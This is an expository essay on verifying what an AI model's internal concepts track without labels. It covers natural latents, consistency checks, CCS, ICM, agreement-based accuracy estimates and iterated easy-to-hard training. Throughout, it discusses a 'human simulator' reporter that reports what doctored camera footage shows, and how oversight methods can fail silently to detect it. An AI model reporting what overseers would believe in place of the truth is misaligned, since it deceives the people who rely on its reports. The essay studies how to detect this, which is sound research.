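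Even when there is a natural latent, someone has to name it. The theorem fixes a variable only up to relabelling, so a network could represent temperature in Celsius, in Fahrenheit or on a scrambled scale where 20 degrees becomes 71 and 21 degrees becomes 3. The number of labels needed depends on what else researchers know:

- If the variable has only two values and the researcher knows which property it tracks, one label is enough. Once "present" is attached to one value, the other must mean "gone".
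- If the variable has a hundred unrelated values, nearly every value needs its own label.
- If the variable rises in proportion to temperature, two labels fix the scale, for example from melting ice and boiling water.

Researchers also have to find out which natural latent a word refers to. A vault contains many, such as the air temperature, the colour of the walls and the position of the door. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Ordinary labels may settle this quickly, since tests would soon include cases where the diamond moves but the wall colour stays the same.

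So premise 3 can fail in favourable conditions. Suppose a tumour always leaves one chemical trace in a patient's blood and another in their breath, and the two measurements have nothing else in common. Doctors can see large tumours on a scan but cannot read either trace. If a medical model contains a yes/no variable that mediates between the measurements and is redundant across them, labels from patients with large tumours could identify it as "has a tumour". Doctors could then trust its value for a patient whose tumour is too small to see. They would have to know that the same statistical relationship holds for small tumours, but they would not need to have diagnosed any patient with one.

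The transistor attack is different because one of the observables is misleading. If the doctored footage is identical to footage from an ordinary night, no function of the footage can give "present" on one night and "gone" on the other. The diamond's real location therefore cannot be exactly redundant across the footage and any other observable, and whether it is approximately redundant depends on how often someone fools the camera perfectly.

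### How a small average error can hide a large failure

Since the error is an average over all cases, it can be tiny even if the translation fails completely on some of them. This follows from Wentworth and Lorell's definitions, though they do not calculate how bad it could be.

Suppose Alice has a yes/no variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, and Bob's variable determines it to within 0.001 bits. Bob's variable also registers when someone has tampered with the camera, which happens on 0.1% of nights. On those nights it contains no information about the diamond, so Alice's answer might as well be a coin toss. It is perfect on every other night. The average uncertainty is

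0.999 × 0 bits + 0.001 × 1 bit = 0.001 bits.

The bound holds even though the translation is useless on every night when someone tampers with the camera. Carol's coin shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with nearly all the uncertainty in the coins that are close to fair. If Bob's variable did not register the tampering, the same bound would be stricter. With mistakes spread evenly over its two answers, it could be wrong about only one night in 15,000. Neither figure would hold if a planner made tampered nights common.

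Even if the error were zero, researchers would still need labels. Bob's variable could have three values, which in effect mean "present", "gone" and "gone, but the camera shows a diamond", and so determine Alice's variable perfectly. Researchers who have labels only from ordinary nights can name the first two values, but not the third. If they guess that the third value means "present", because the video shows a diamond on those nights, they will end up with the human simulator even though Bob's variable contains the right answer.

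Approximate naturalness may also fail to separate the intended concept from its rival. Let *X*₁ be whether the footage shows a diamond, and *X*₂ be whether a jeweller finds one the next morning. Suppose the diamond is missing on half of the nights, the jeweller is always right, and the footage is wrong only during a transistor attack, which occurs on one night in 10,000. Compare two variables:

| | The diamond is really there | The footage shows a diamond |
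|---|---|---|
| Error in mediation | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty given the footage | 0.0014 bits | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty given the jeweller's report | 0 bits | 0.0014 bits |

Each variable coincides with one of the observables, so each mediates perfectly. Each is also almost recoverable from the other observable. The two variables therefore satisfy the conditions for an approximate natural latent equally well. Theorem 1 correctly implies that either one nearly determines the other, but they take opposite values during every attack.

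More observables can make the data favour the intended concept over what the footage shows, without any labels. Suppose there is also a scale under the pedestal that the attack does not affect. During an attack, the scale reading and the jeweller's report match each other but not the footage. The diamond's real presence still explains all the connections between the three, but what the footage shows no longer does.

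This is an advantage over adding more labelled nights, but a fragile one. The difference is only 0.0014 bits, about a fortieth of the error in the coin example, so a researcher who accepts approximations of that size would not notice it. The advantage also depends on someone having included an instrument that the attack doesn't affect. If a thief left a fake of the right weight that also fooled the jeweller, all three observables would give the same wrong answer.

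### What matching predictions can fix

Statisticians call a model's latent variables identifiable if the probabilities of the observables determine them, apart from a specified kind of relabelling. Natural latents are identifiable because of conditions on the variables. Other results establish identifiability from the form of the model, and one of these applies to language models.

Many language models predict the next word by comparing two lists of numbers. The network turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector **f**(*x*), which is its final layer of activations, and it stores a vector **g**(*y*) for each possible next word *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*)). Now take two networks of this form with the same number of dimensions, *d*, and suppose they give every word the same probability after every text. Let **f**\* and **g**\* be the second network's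 vectors, and choose any word *y*₀ for comparison. Since the networks agree on how much more likely *y* is than *y*₀,

**f**(*x*) · [**g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀)] = **f**\*(*x*) · [**g**\*(*y*) − **g**\*(*y*₀)].

Each word *y* gives one such equation. If the first network has *d* words whose difference vectors point in independent directions, the equations have a single solution for **f**(*x*):

**f**(*x*) = *A* **f**\*(*x*)

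The matrix *A* depends only on the word vectors, so it is the same for every text. The two networks' final activations are therefore the same up to a linear transformation, even if the networks started from different random weights.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for natural latents in that it restricts how complicated the translation can be. If a linear probe for "diamond" works on the first network, researchers can use *A* to calculate the corresponding probe for the second without new labels. The new probe will classify every text the same way as the old one, including texts that nobody could label, so it will also repeat all of the old one's mistakes.

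The assumptions are also demanding. Both networks must have the same kind of output layer and the same number of dimensions, so the result does not relate a network to a person. It covers only the final activations, whereas a concept might be easier to find in an earlier layer. It also requires the predictions to match exactly. If one dimension of the final activations affects only the probability of a very rare word, two networks could differ greatly along it while making almost identical predictions on average. Similarly, two variables can be equally natural and still give different answers for every attack.

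### Whether different minds will find the same structure

The theorems assume that a model's variables are natural, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons to expect this. A natural latent contains only what is needed to connect the two parts, so a system that can pass on only limited information will tend to keep the latent and discard the rest. A natural latent also contains everything that can be recovered from each part alone, so a system that has to reason with some of its inputs missing will tend to track it.

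They also point to evidence that minds converge, including how few examples babies need to learn a word. Interpretability researchers find what look like human concepts in neural networks, and engineers have had some success merging parts of different networks, which would be surprising if the networks' internal representations had little in common.

The convergence between networks has a more ordinary explanation. Most large models learn from text and photographs made by people. The photographs show things people found interesting, at a scale people can see, in roughly the light that human eyes detect. Two networks trained on different collections have therefore still learned from much the same source. The way engineers build and train them also biases both toward simple, smooth functions. They could therefore develop similar concepts even if nature had no privileged set.

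The evidence that networks converge on the same concepts is also much stronger for edges than for "dog" or "tree". Many image networks contain units that detect edges, but edge detection is close to the mathematically best way to summarise small patches of an image, so almost any successful network would learn it. Researchers are more likely to notice and report a unit that resembles something familiar than one that responds to a mixture of cat faces and car fronts.

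This explanation is consistent with the theorems but challenges the further claim that the variables people care about will usually be natural latents. Combining more kinds of data might not help, since satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed to measure what they considered important. A model trained only on simulations of protein folding might build its representations around quantities that have no everyday name. Even the gas example involves choices, such as how large the chunks are and how long to wait before predicting them.

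*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, an essay on why agents favour some concepts over others, gives the best available reply. It relies on Wentworth's point that how a gas's molecules move leaves only a few quantities useful for prediction, whoever the observer is. The essay adds a more general result, the Telephone Theorem, which states very roughly that when information passes through many stages, only information that is almost perfectly conserved at nearly every stage survives. Distant observers can therefore learn only about the quantities that survive, whichever instruments they use.

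The reply is convincing for gases, but extending it to diamonds, trees and health is much less secure. According to the essay, a fuller account of environmental structure still has to be worked out. The essay also expresses the hope that three separate approaches (translation between agents, the structure of the environment and the structure of minds) will single out the same concepts. Such agreement would be strong evidence that those concepts are natural, but nobody has yet shown it. One commenter argued that dividing a world model into concepts requires a further choice, which the model does not determine.

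The two explanations have different implications for hidden-answer cases. If networks share human concepts because they learn from human data, the match should be least reliable where that data runs out, as it does with the physics behind the transistor attack. If they share concepts because of how the environment works, the match could extend to things no person has observed. Researchers could train a network on the positions of simulated molecules, with no human text or images, and check whether it represents temperature. If it did, that would support the environmental explanation for gases, but researchers would still need to check whether something similar is true of "healthy".

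## Consistency checks that use no labels

A consistency check tests whether answers fit together, without requiring testers to know which answers are correct. If a reporter answers that the diamond is in the vault and also that it is in a robber's van, testers can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing where the diamond is. Like looking inside the model, a consistency check is an attempt to deny premise 1, and testers can run it on a hidden-answer case as easily as on an ordinary night.

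If answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Finding no contradictions proves much less, because consistent answers may all be wrong. During a transistor attack, for example, the human simulator would answer that the diamond is on its pedestal, that the robber's van is empty and that nobody has touched the camera. These answers are consistent because the doctored video gives a viewer a false but coherent picture of the night.

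### Contradictions in chess, forecasting and law

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran such checks on models whose individual answers people have no good way to grade. Each check is a rule of the form

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to case *x*. *P* is a relation between the cases that people can verify, and *Q* is a relation that the correct answers must then have, whatever they are. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning therefore has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through.

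One of the models was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Nobody can say what the correct score of a complicated position is, but a beginner can see that certain pairs of positions must have the same score. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board cannot change the correct score. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result.

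Leela mostly passed. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns and found that rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Some of the rare failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then a 0% chance after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

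They also ran an automated search that kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger. On the strongest version they tried, the search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Building the adversary that beat KataGo required knowing who had won each game, but this search used the size of the contradiction instead. Testers could therefore look for a reporter's mistakes about the diamond without knowing where the diamond was, though they would find only mistakes that break a rule they had thought to check.

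Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probability that something happens and the probability that it does not should add to 1, but for 10.9% of GPT-4's question pairs the sum was off by more than 0.2. When they instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, that share fell to 2.9%. But the share of questions on which rewording changed GPT-4's forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model can apparently improve on one check without becoming more coherent in general, which is a problem because testers can run only a limited number of checks.

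The legal experiments included bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version of the same suspect with a worse criminal record. The failure rate was lower than in the forecasting tests, probably because each record contained only a few facts, which a simple rule can handle consistently. Fluri and colleagues point out that such a rule need not be legally correct.

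People can be consistent and wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts and asked which post in each pair a man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other, but only 60% were right, and guessing would give 50%.

Psychologists have faced a similar problem. They have no accepted measure of anxiety, for example, to check an anxiety questionnaire against. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists could still validate such a test by seeing whether its scores behave as a theory of the trait predicts. If the theory implies that anxiety rises before exams and falls with treatment, the scores should do both. A failed prediction casts doubt on the test or the theory, while a successful one supports both, but only to the extent that other traits would not have behaved the same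 way. A questionnaire that measured tiredness instead might also give higher scores before exams.

### Searching for something that behaves like truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to a language model's activations. Its premise is that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on one such property, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

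CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for each text and adjusts them to remove the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". It then fits a linear probe that converts the activations for the two texts into probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Nobody provides the answers. The method just looks for the weights that give the lowest total of

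loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from always answering 50%. For example:

- Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01.
- Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.
- Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

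The loss stays the same if *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are swapped on every question, so it cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced CCS, uses labels to choose the orientation that is right more than half the time. This takes very few labels, and relying on them would matter little if the probe could only be tracking truth or falsehood.

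Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that there are many others. A probe can track any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of words, by outputting *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that have the feature and the reverse for questions that don't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible score. The odd-number probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats birds?" because each question has three words.

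Their second theorem covers probes that fall short of a perfect score. Starting from any probe, choose any set of answers, and on each question where the probe gives a different one, replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has exactly the same loss. (This uses a corrected version of the loss, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

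Like Putnam's argument, these theorems show that an unwanted interpretation exists, but not that anyone would arrive at it. A linear probe may be unable to count words, and the fitting procedure may tend to find truth for reasons unrelated to the loss. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice. They compared it with two standard methods that look for the most prominent pattern in the activations and ignore consistency. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and the other sorted the activations into two clusters.

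They asked a 70-billion-parameter language model called Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and changed the texts in two ways:

- **A random word:** They ended half of the texts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and clustering had learned to tell the two words apart, and so had many of the CCS probes.
- **Someone's opinion:** They added a sentence giving the view of a character called Alice, which they chose at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of judging the review.

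A probe fitted with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still there, but the other methods had found something more prominent.

In a subtler experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company. The prompt did not include her answer for the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly avoided the mistake.

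Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, for example, a probe could have predicted it by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. They also found that CCS and PCA gave similar answers more often than their accuracies alone would explain. This suggests that the consistency condition contributes little and CCS works mostly because comparing a "Yes" text with a "No" text makes truth stand out.

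Better checks would probably eliminate "Banana". They would be less useful for ruling out a model's representation of what somebody believes, because a reasonable person's beliefs satisfy most of the conditions that truth does. Someone who believes the diamond is in the vault also believes it is not in the van. One of the inventors of CCS suggested that only a few features of a model would be this truth-like, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues expect a long list, since representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Even a list of two would be a problem if the other item was what human evaluators believe, because neither consistency checks nor labels from the easy set could separate the two.

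### Asking for labels that predict each other

The method that Wen and colleagues propose, internal coherence maximization (ICM), asks for more than logical consistency. It gives a language model a set of unlabelled cases and looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α · Σ log *P*(label *i* | case *i*, all the other labelled cases) − number of contradictions

*P* is the model's probability for a label given the other labels, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which tends to happen when the labels all follow one concept that the model has already learned. The penalty for contradictions is included mainly because identical labels are also easy to predict.

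Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing statements. The first pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The second pair makes the same comparison between writing correct code and cheating on software tests. To be logically consistent, the labels must mark exactly one statement in each pair as true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that treats honesty and correct code as more harmless gets the highest score because its labels are the easiest for the model to predict. Unlike CCS, ICM can also determine which way round the labels should go, because the model has learned what "harmless" means.

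There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It removes any contradictions that a new label creates, and usually keeps the change if the score improves.

They then trained Llama 3 models on ICM's labels, or showed the models those labels as examples. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models given labels from people or benchmarks, and with that of CCS.

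| Task | Given labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

Wen and colleagues thought these results looked too good to be true. They deleted the labels from the files and reran the search, and one of the researchers replicated the findings with a different model and separate code.

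The result on misconceptions counts against the model having settled on "most people believe this", which would have scored badly. It does not count against "a well-informed person believes this", because well-informed people wrote the benchmark's answers. The blog posts are closer to a hidden-answer case. People could barely beat chance at guessing the bloggers' gender, but ICM brought out an ability the model already had, and its answers were scored against what the bloggers had said about their own gender. So a search for coherence can recover knowledge that the testers do not have.

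Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can find a concept only if it is salient to the model, meaning that it stands out among the concepts the model might apply. In another experiment, they designed a task to be impossible for ICM. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM's answers were no more accurate than guessing.

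*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this dependence theoretically. It treats coherence as a way to choose among the many sets of answers that fit any existing labels, using the pretrained model to rank them. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data. It also describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised, although the search for coherence uses no labels.

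A model that learned from human text might well meet this condition for school maths. There is less reason to expect it to do so for the transistor attack. Labels based on what the camera shows would predict each other very well, and nobody has written about a case where this trick made the camera wrong. Wen and colleagues say that when developers use ICM to train a model to follow written principles, people still have to check that the model interprets those principles as intended.

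### When something else is more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. Truth is often the most salient feature in a benchmark, about half of the statements are true, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets that each lack one of these advantages and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels as examples. In previous work, this method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

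Their first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem. In one version, the prompt also mentions that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. The professor's answer is therefore no guide to which solution is right, but including it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that more salient features are more likely to distract a model, and that deference to an authority is more salient than grammar.

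The second dataset consists of public statements that people had rated for factual accuracy and political leaning, where the two were unrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Most methods still matched the political labels better when the question was whether the statement was factually correct, and the only exceptions combined the outputs of many PCA probes.

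This failure resembles the human simulator more than the "Banana" experiment did. Political leaning is a coherent concept that the model already represents and that applies sensibly to new cases, so the answers would pass many consistency checks even though they answer the wrong question.

Canavan and colleagues also included easy-to-hard methods, which fit a probe on easy labelled cases and apply it to harder ones. The easy cases were statements about which of two numbers is larger. The results were mixed:

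- **Political statements:** The easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness.
- **Malicious commands:** The task was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. The measure was the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 50% for guessing. The easy-to-hard probe scored 87% with the larger model, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the smaller model it scored only 67%.
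- **Questions without objective answers:** They mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. All the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, including the easy-to-hard ones.

The probe did well on commands because it never used the unbalanced data. But Canavan and colleagues describe some of their datasets as unrealistic, particularly the mixture of maths and politics, where some methods learned only to tell the two sources apart. They also tried combining methods, for example by giving more weight to the probes that did best on the easy cases. This sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

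Canavan and colleagues could discover these failures only because they had the true labels for a separate set of test cases. They even used true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true". Without labels, a probe that had learned political leaning would have produced confident, orderly answers, and nothing in them would have revealed the mistake. The researchers warn that such failures may stay "silent" in real use, for instance if someone relies on one of these methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice.

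### Working out accuracy from disagreements

CCS and ICM compare one model's answers to different questions. Testers can learn more by comparing different judges' answers to the same question, and under the right conditions that comparison refutes the numbered argument.

Suppose doctors want to know how accurate a medical model's concept "has a tumour" is for patients whose tumours are too small to appear on any scan. They also have a blood test and a breath test, but they do not know how accurate either of those is. The three judges give a yes/no answer for each patient, and the doctors count how often each pair agrees:

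| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Concept and blood test | 74% |
| Concept and breath test | 66% |
| Blood test and breath test | 62% |

Assume that the judges' errors are independent of one another and of the true answer. In other words, a mistake by one judge does not make a mistake by another more likely, and each judge is equally accurate for patients with and without tumours. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the accuracies of the concept, the blood test and the breath test. Two judges agree on a yes/no question if both are right or both are wrong, so for the first pair

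agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

This becomes simpler if *e* = 2*a* − 1 measures how far a judge is above chance, so that *e* is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Multiplying out gives

2 × agreement − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂.

The three agreement rates therefore provide three equations:

*e*₁*e*₂ = 0.48
*e*₁*e*₃ = 0.32
*e*₂*e*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the concept's own score:

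*e*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *e*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If the judges do better than chance, it is 0.8. The other equations then give *e*₂ = 0.6 and *e*₃ = 0.4, so the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, found without anyone having diagnosed a patient.

The negative solution gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which would mean the judges are usually wrong in the same direction. The products are all positive, so the three scores must have the same sign. The doctors can therefore exclude this solution if they know that at least one of the three beats chance.

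Two judges would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if doctors give both to two populations with different rates of the disease, provided that the tests' errors are independent and each test has the same error rates in both populations.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) proves a much more general result for three sources of evidence that are independent once the true answer is known. The result allows more than two possible answers, different error rates for each answer, and measures of error that account for a model's confidence. The new cases can also be very different from those the model learned from. The tester only needs the three sources to be independent in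 this way on the new cases, so the method avoids the zero denominator that makes random testing fail.

The method needs more cases than ordinary testing does, and the number grows quickly if the judges are only slightly better than chance, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. In the tumour example, estimating the concept's accuracy to a given precision takes about seven times as many unlabelled patients as labelled ones. The larger sample is often worthwhile, since unlabelled cases tend to be easy to obtain, and for small tumours it may be impossible to get labels.

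The three judges show that premise 1 is false, because the doctors learned how accurate the concept is on hidden-answer cases without knowing the correct answer to any of them. If the concept had been a rival that recognised only tumours visible on a scan, the doctors could have detected this from how often it agreed with the other two tests. But they had to assume that the three judges make errors independently, which they might justify from biology if nothing that disturbs the blood test also disturbs the breath test or the concept.

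### What the judges agree about

The calculation gives each judge's accuracy relative to whatever hidden variable makes the judges independent, and the data do not require that variable to be the truth. Steinhardt and Liang give the simple example of the meanings of "0" and "1" being swapped between training and testing. Unlabelled data could not reveal the swap, so their method assumes that the model still has the labels roughly the right way round.

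A worse problem arises if the judges share a source of error. Suppose three reporters answer questions about the diamond, and all of them imitate what a viewer of the video would believe. They imitate the viewer correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their slips are independent. They will then agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of nights, exactly as the medical judges did, and the calculation will again produce accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Now suppose a planner doctors the video on 40% of nights, so that the viewer is right on only 60%. If the slips are equally common on doctored and ordinary nights, the first reporter is right about the diamond

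0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of the time, and the others are right 56% and 54% of the time. All three still beat chance, so that condition does not help. Adding more reporters of the same kind would not help either, because "what a viewer would believe" would explain all their agreements perfectly.

The calculation can rank the only judge who is always right as the worst. If we replace the third reporter with a jeweller who inspects the vault every night and is never wrong, the jeweller agrees with the first reporter on 58% of nights and with the second on 56%. The same equations then give accuracies of 90% and 80% for the two reporters, and 60% for the jeweller. These accuracies measure how well each judge matches the viewer's belief rather than the truth, because two of the three judges follow that belief.

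The testers could discover that something is wrong by adding a second independent witness, such as the scale under the pedestal, which is also never fooled. On its own, the scale would appear 60% accurate, just like the jeweller. Two judges who were each 60% accurate and made independent errors would agree on only 52% of nights, but the jeweller and the scale agree every night. No single hidden variable can account for this, so the testers would know that the judges are following at least two different things. To work out which pair is following the diamond, they would have to know something about cameras, scales and jewellers, because they couldn't infer it from the agreement rates.

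## Extending from easy cases and simpler concepts

People usually use easy cases to learn how an instrument behaves. Someone can check a scale against weights they can lift, then use it to weigh things they can't. Testers might validate a learned concept similarly, starting with cases they can label and using each set of cases to check slightly harder ones. If this works, premise 2 describes only where testers start.

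Researchers could keep a single concept, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and widen the range of cases in which they trust it. They could also check several simpler concepts, such as "carbon atom", and define the harder concept in terms of them.

### Widening a concept one round at a time

In 2022 a group of alignment researchers described a precise version of the widening approach. They considered reporters with two properties:

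- **Conservative:** The reporter never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes".
- **Helpful:** The reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

A conservative reporter suits the SmartVault, since rejecting a safe plan usually does less harm than approving one that loses the diamond. But a reporter can be conservative just by answering "no" to everything, or helpful just by answering "yes" to everything, so either property is easy to achieve alone.

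Suppose some method can always find a reporter with both properties, using only labels from the easy set. People could then apply it repeatedly:

1. Let E₀ be the easy set, for example the nights on which the vault operates only one actuator. People label cases from E₀, and the method finds a reporter.
2. Let Y₁ be the cases to which this reporter answers "yes". All these answers are correct, because the reporter is conservative. At least one of the cases is outside E₀, because the reporter is helpful. It might be a night on which the vault operates two actuators.
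3. Treat the new answers as labels, which gives a larger easy set, E₁ = E₀ ∪ Y₁.
4. Find a reporter for E₁, add its "yes" cases to get E₂, and continue.

The researchers combine all the reporters into one that answers "yes" whenever any of them does. The combined reporter is conservative as long as each individual reporter is. The process stops only at a fixed point, which is a set of "yes" cases that another round cannot enlarge. If the method always finds another "yes" case whenever one remains, a fixed point must include every case whose correct answer is "yes". The combined reporter would then be right in every case, including the transistor attack.

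The researchers found this conclusion hard to believe and hoped to turn it into a proof of impossibility, rather than offering it as a way to build such a reporter. If the scheme worked, labels from a few simple nights would be enough to answer every question about the diamond, and any method that could safely extend slightly beyond its labels could extend to every case. They also suspected that extending a concept to very unfamiliar cases depends on people's values, which factual labels would not contain. But they found no formal contradiction, and they acknowledged that they had not shown the process would reach a fixed point.

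### Whether repetition adds anything

Several commenters objected that the later rounds have no new source of information about the right answers. The new labels come from earlier reporters, which depend on the original labels and the method's assumptions. An ideal reasoner who had already drawn every conclusion from the original labels and those assumptions would learn nothing from the new labels.

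The researchers agreed, but replied that the rounds might still help compute what the original information implies. Chess endgames are an example. The rules determine which positions are checkmate. From these, a computer can work out which positions let a player force mate in one move, then in two, and so on. Computers have settled essentially every position with seven or fewer pieces this way, including some that take more than 500 moves to win. These results follow from the rules alone, but go far beyond what people could judge.

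This works because the rules connect each position to the next. If a player can move to a position that is already known to be winning, the current position is winning too. No known rule connects a night with one actuator to a transistor attack in this way. One commenter pointed out that two possible worlds could have the same labels on the easy set but different correct answers for a case outside it. A method that never gives a false "yes" in either world would have to answer "no" to that case in both.

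The researchers replied that this argument would seem to rule out cat classifiers too, but nobody requires cat classifiers to be right every time. Certainty about the diamond requires ruling out one of the two worlds by assumption, and repeating the method does not provide that assumption.

Even if every round succeeds, the growing set may never cover all the cases. In another commenter's example, the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. Each round deletes one space from the end of an essay and checks whether the shorter version is already in the easy set. The first round settles essays over the limit by one final space, the second settles those over by two, and so on forever. But the process would never settle an essay with 200,000 characters of actual text.

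The researchers accepted this and suggested requiring each round to settle a certain share of the remaining cases. If the share were 10%, about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of the original unsettled cases would remain after 50 rounds. This would rule out the trick with the spaces, but each round would have to achieve much more, and transistor attacks could still be among the last 0.5%.

### When a wrong answer becomes a label

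Real reporters sometimes give a false "yes". Suppose each round has a 0.99 chance of adding only correct labels, regardless of earlier rounds, and nobody removes wrong labels. The chance that every label is still correct after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this chance falls and how much a more reliable method would help.

| Rounds | 0.99 per round | 0.999 per round |
|---|---|---|
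| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

One wrong label may do little harm by itself, but the next reporter learns from it and may make similar mistakes on harder cases, where nobody can check. One commenter blamed this on treating a reporter's guesses as equal to the original labels, and proposed giving the guesses less confidence the further they are from the easy set. This would prevent false certainty, but might leave little confidence for the cases people most want to settle.

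The researchers suggested training several reporters and answering "yes" only if they all agree. If two reporters each give a false "yes" in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both give a false "yes" in only 0.01%. If they make the same errors, the rate stays at 1%. To make the errors more independent, the researchers proposed giving each reporter a different kind of sensor, such as a camera, a laser scanner or a microphone. But the reporters would still learn from the same human labels, so they could all learn to report what people would conclude.

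In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran a similar process on problems whose answers a computer can work out. They trained a small language model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and they trained it on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct answer for numbers longer than 16 digits.

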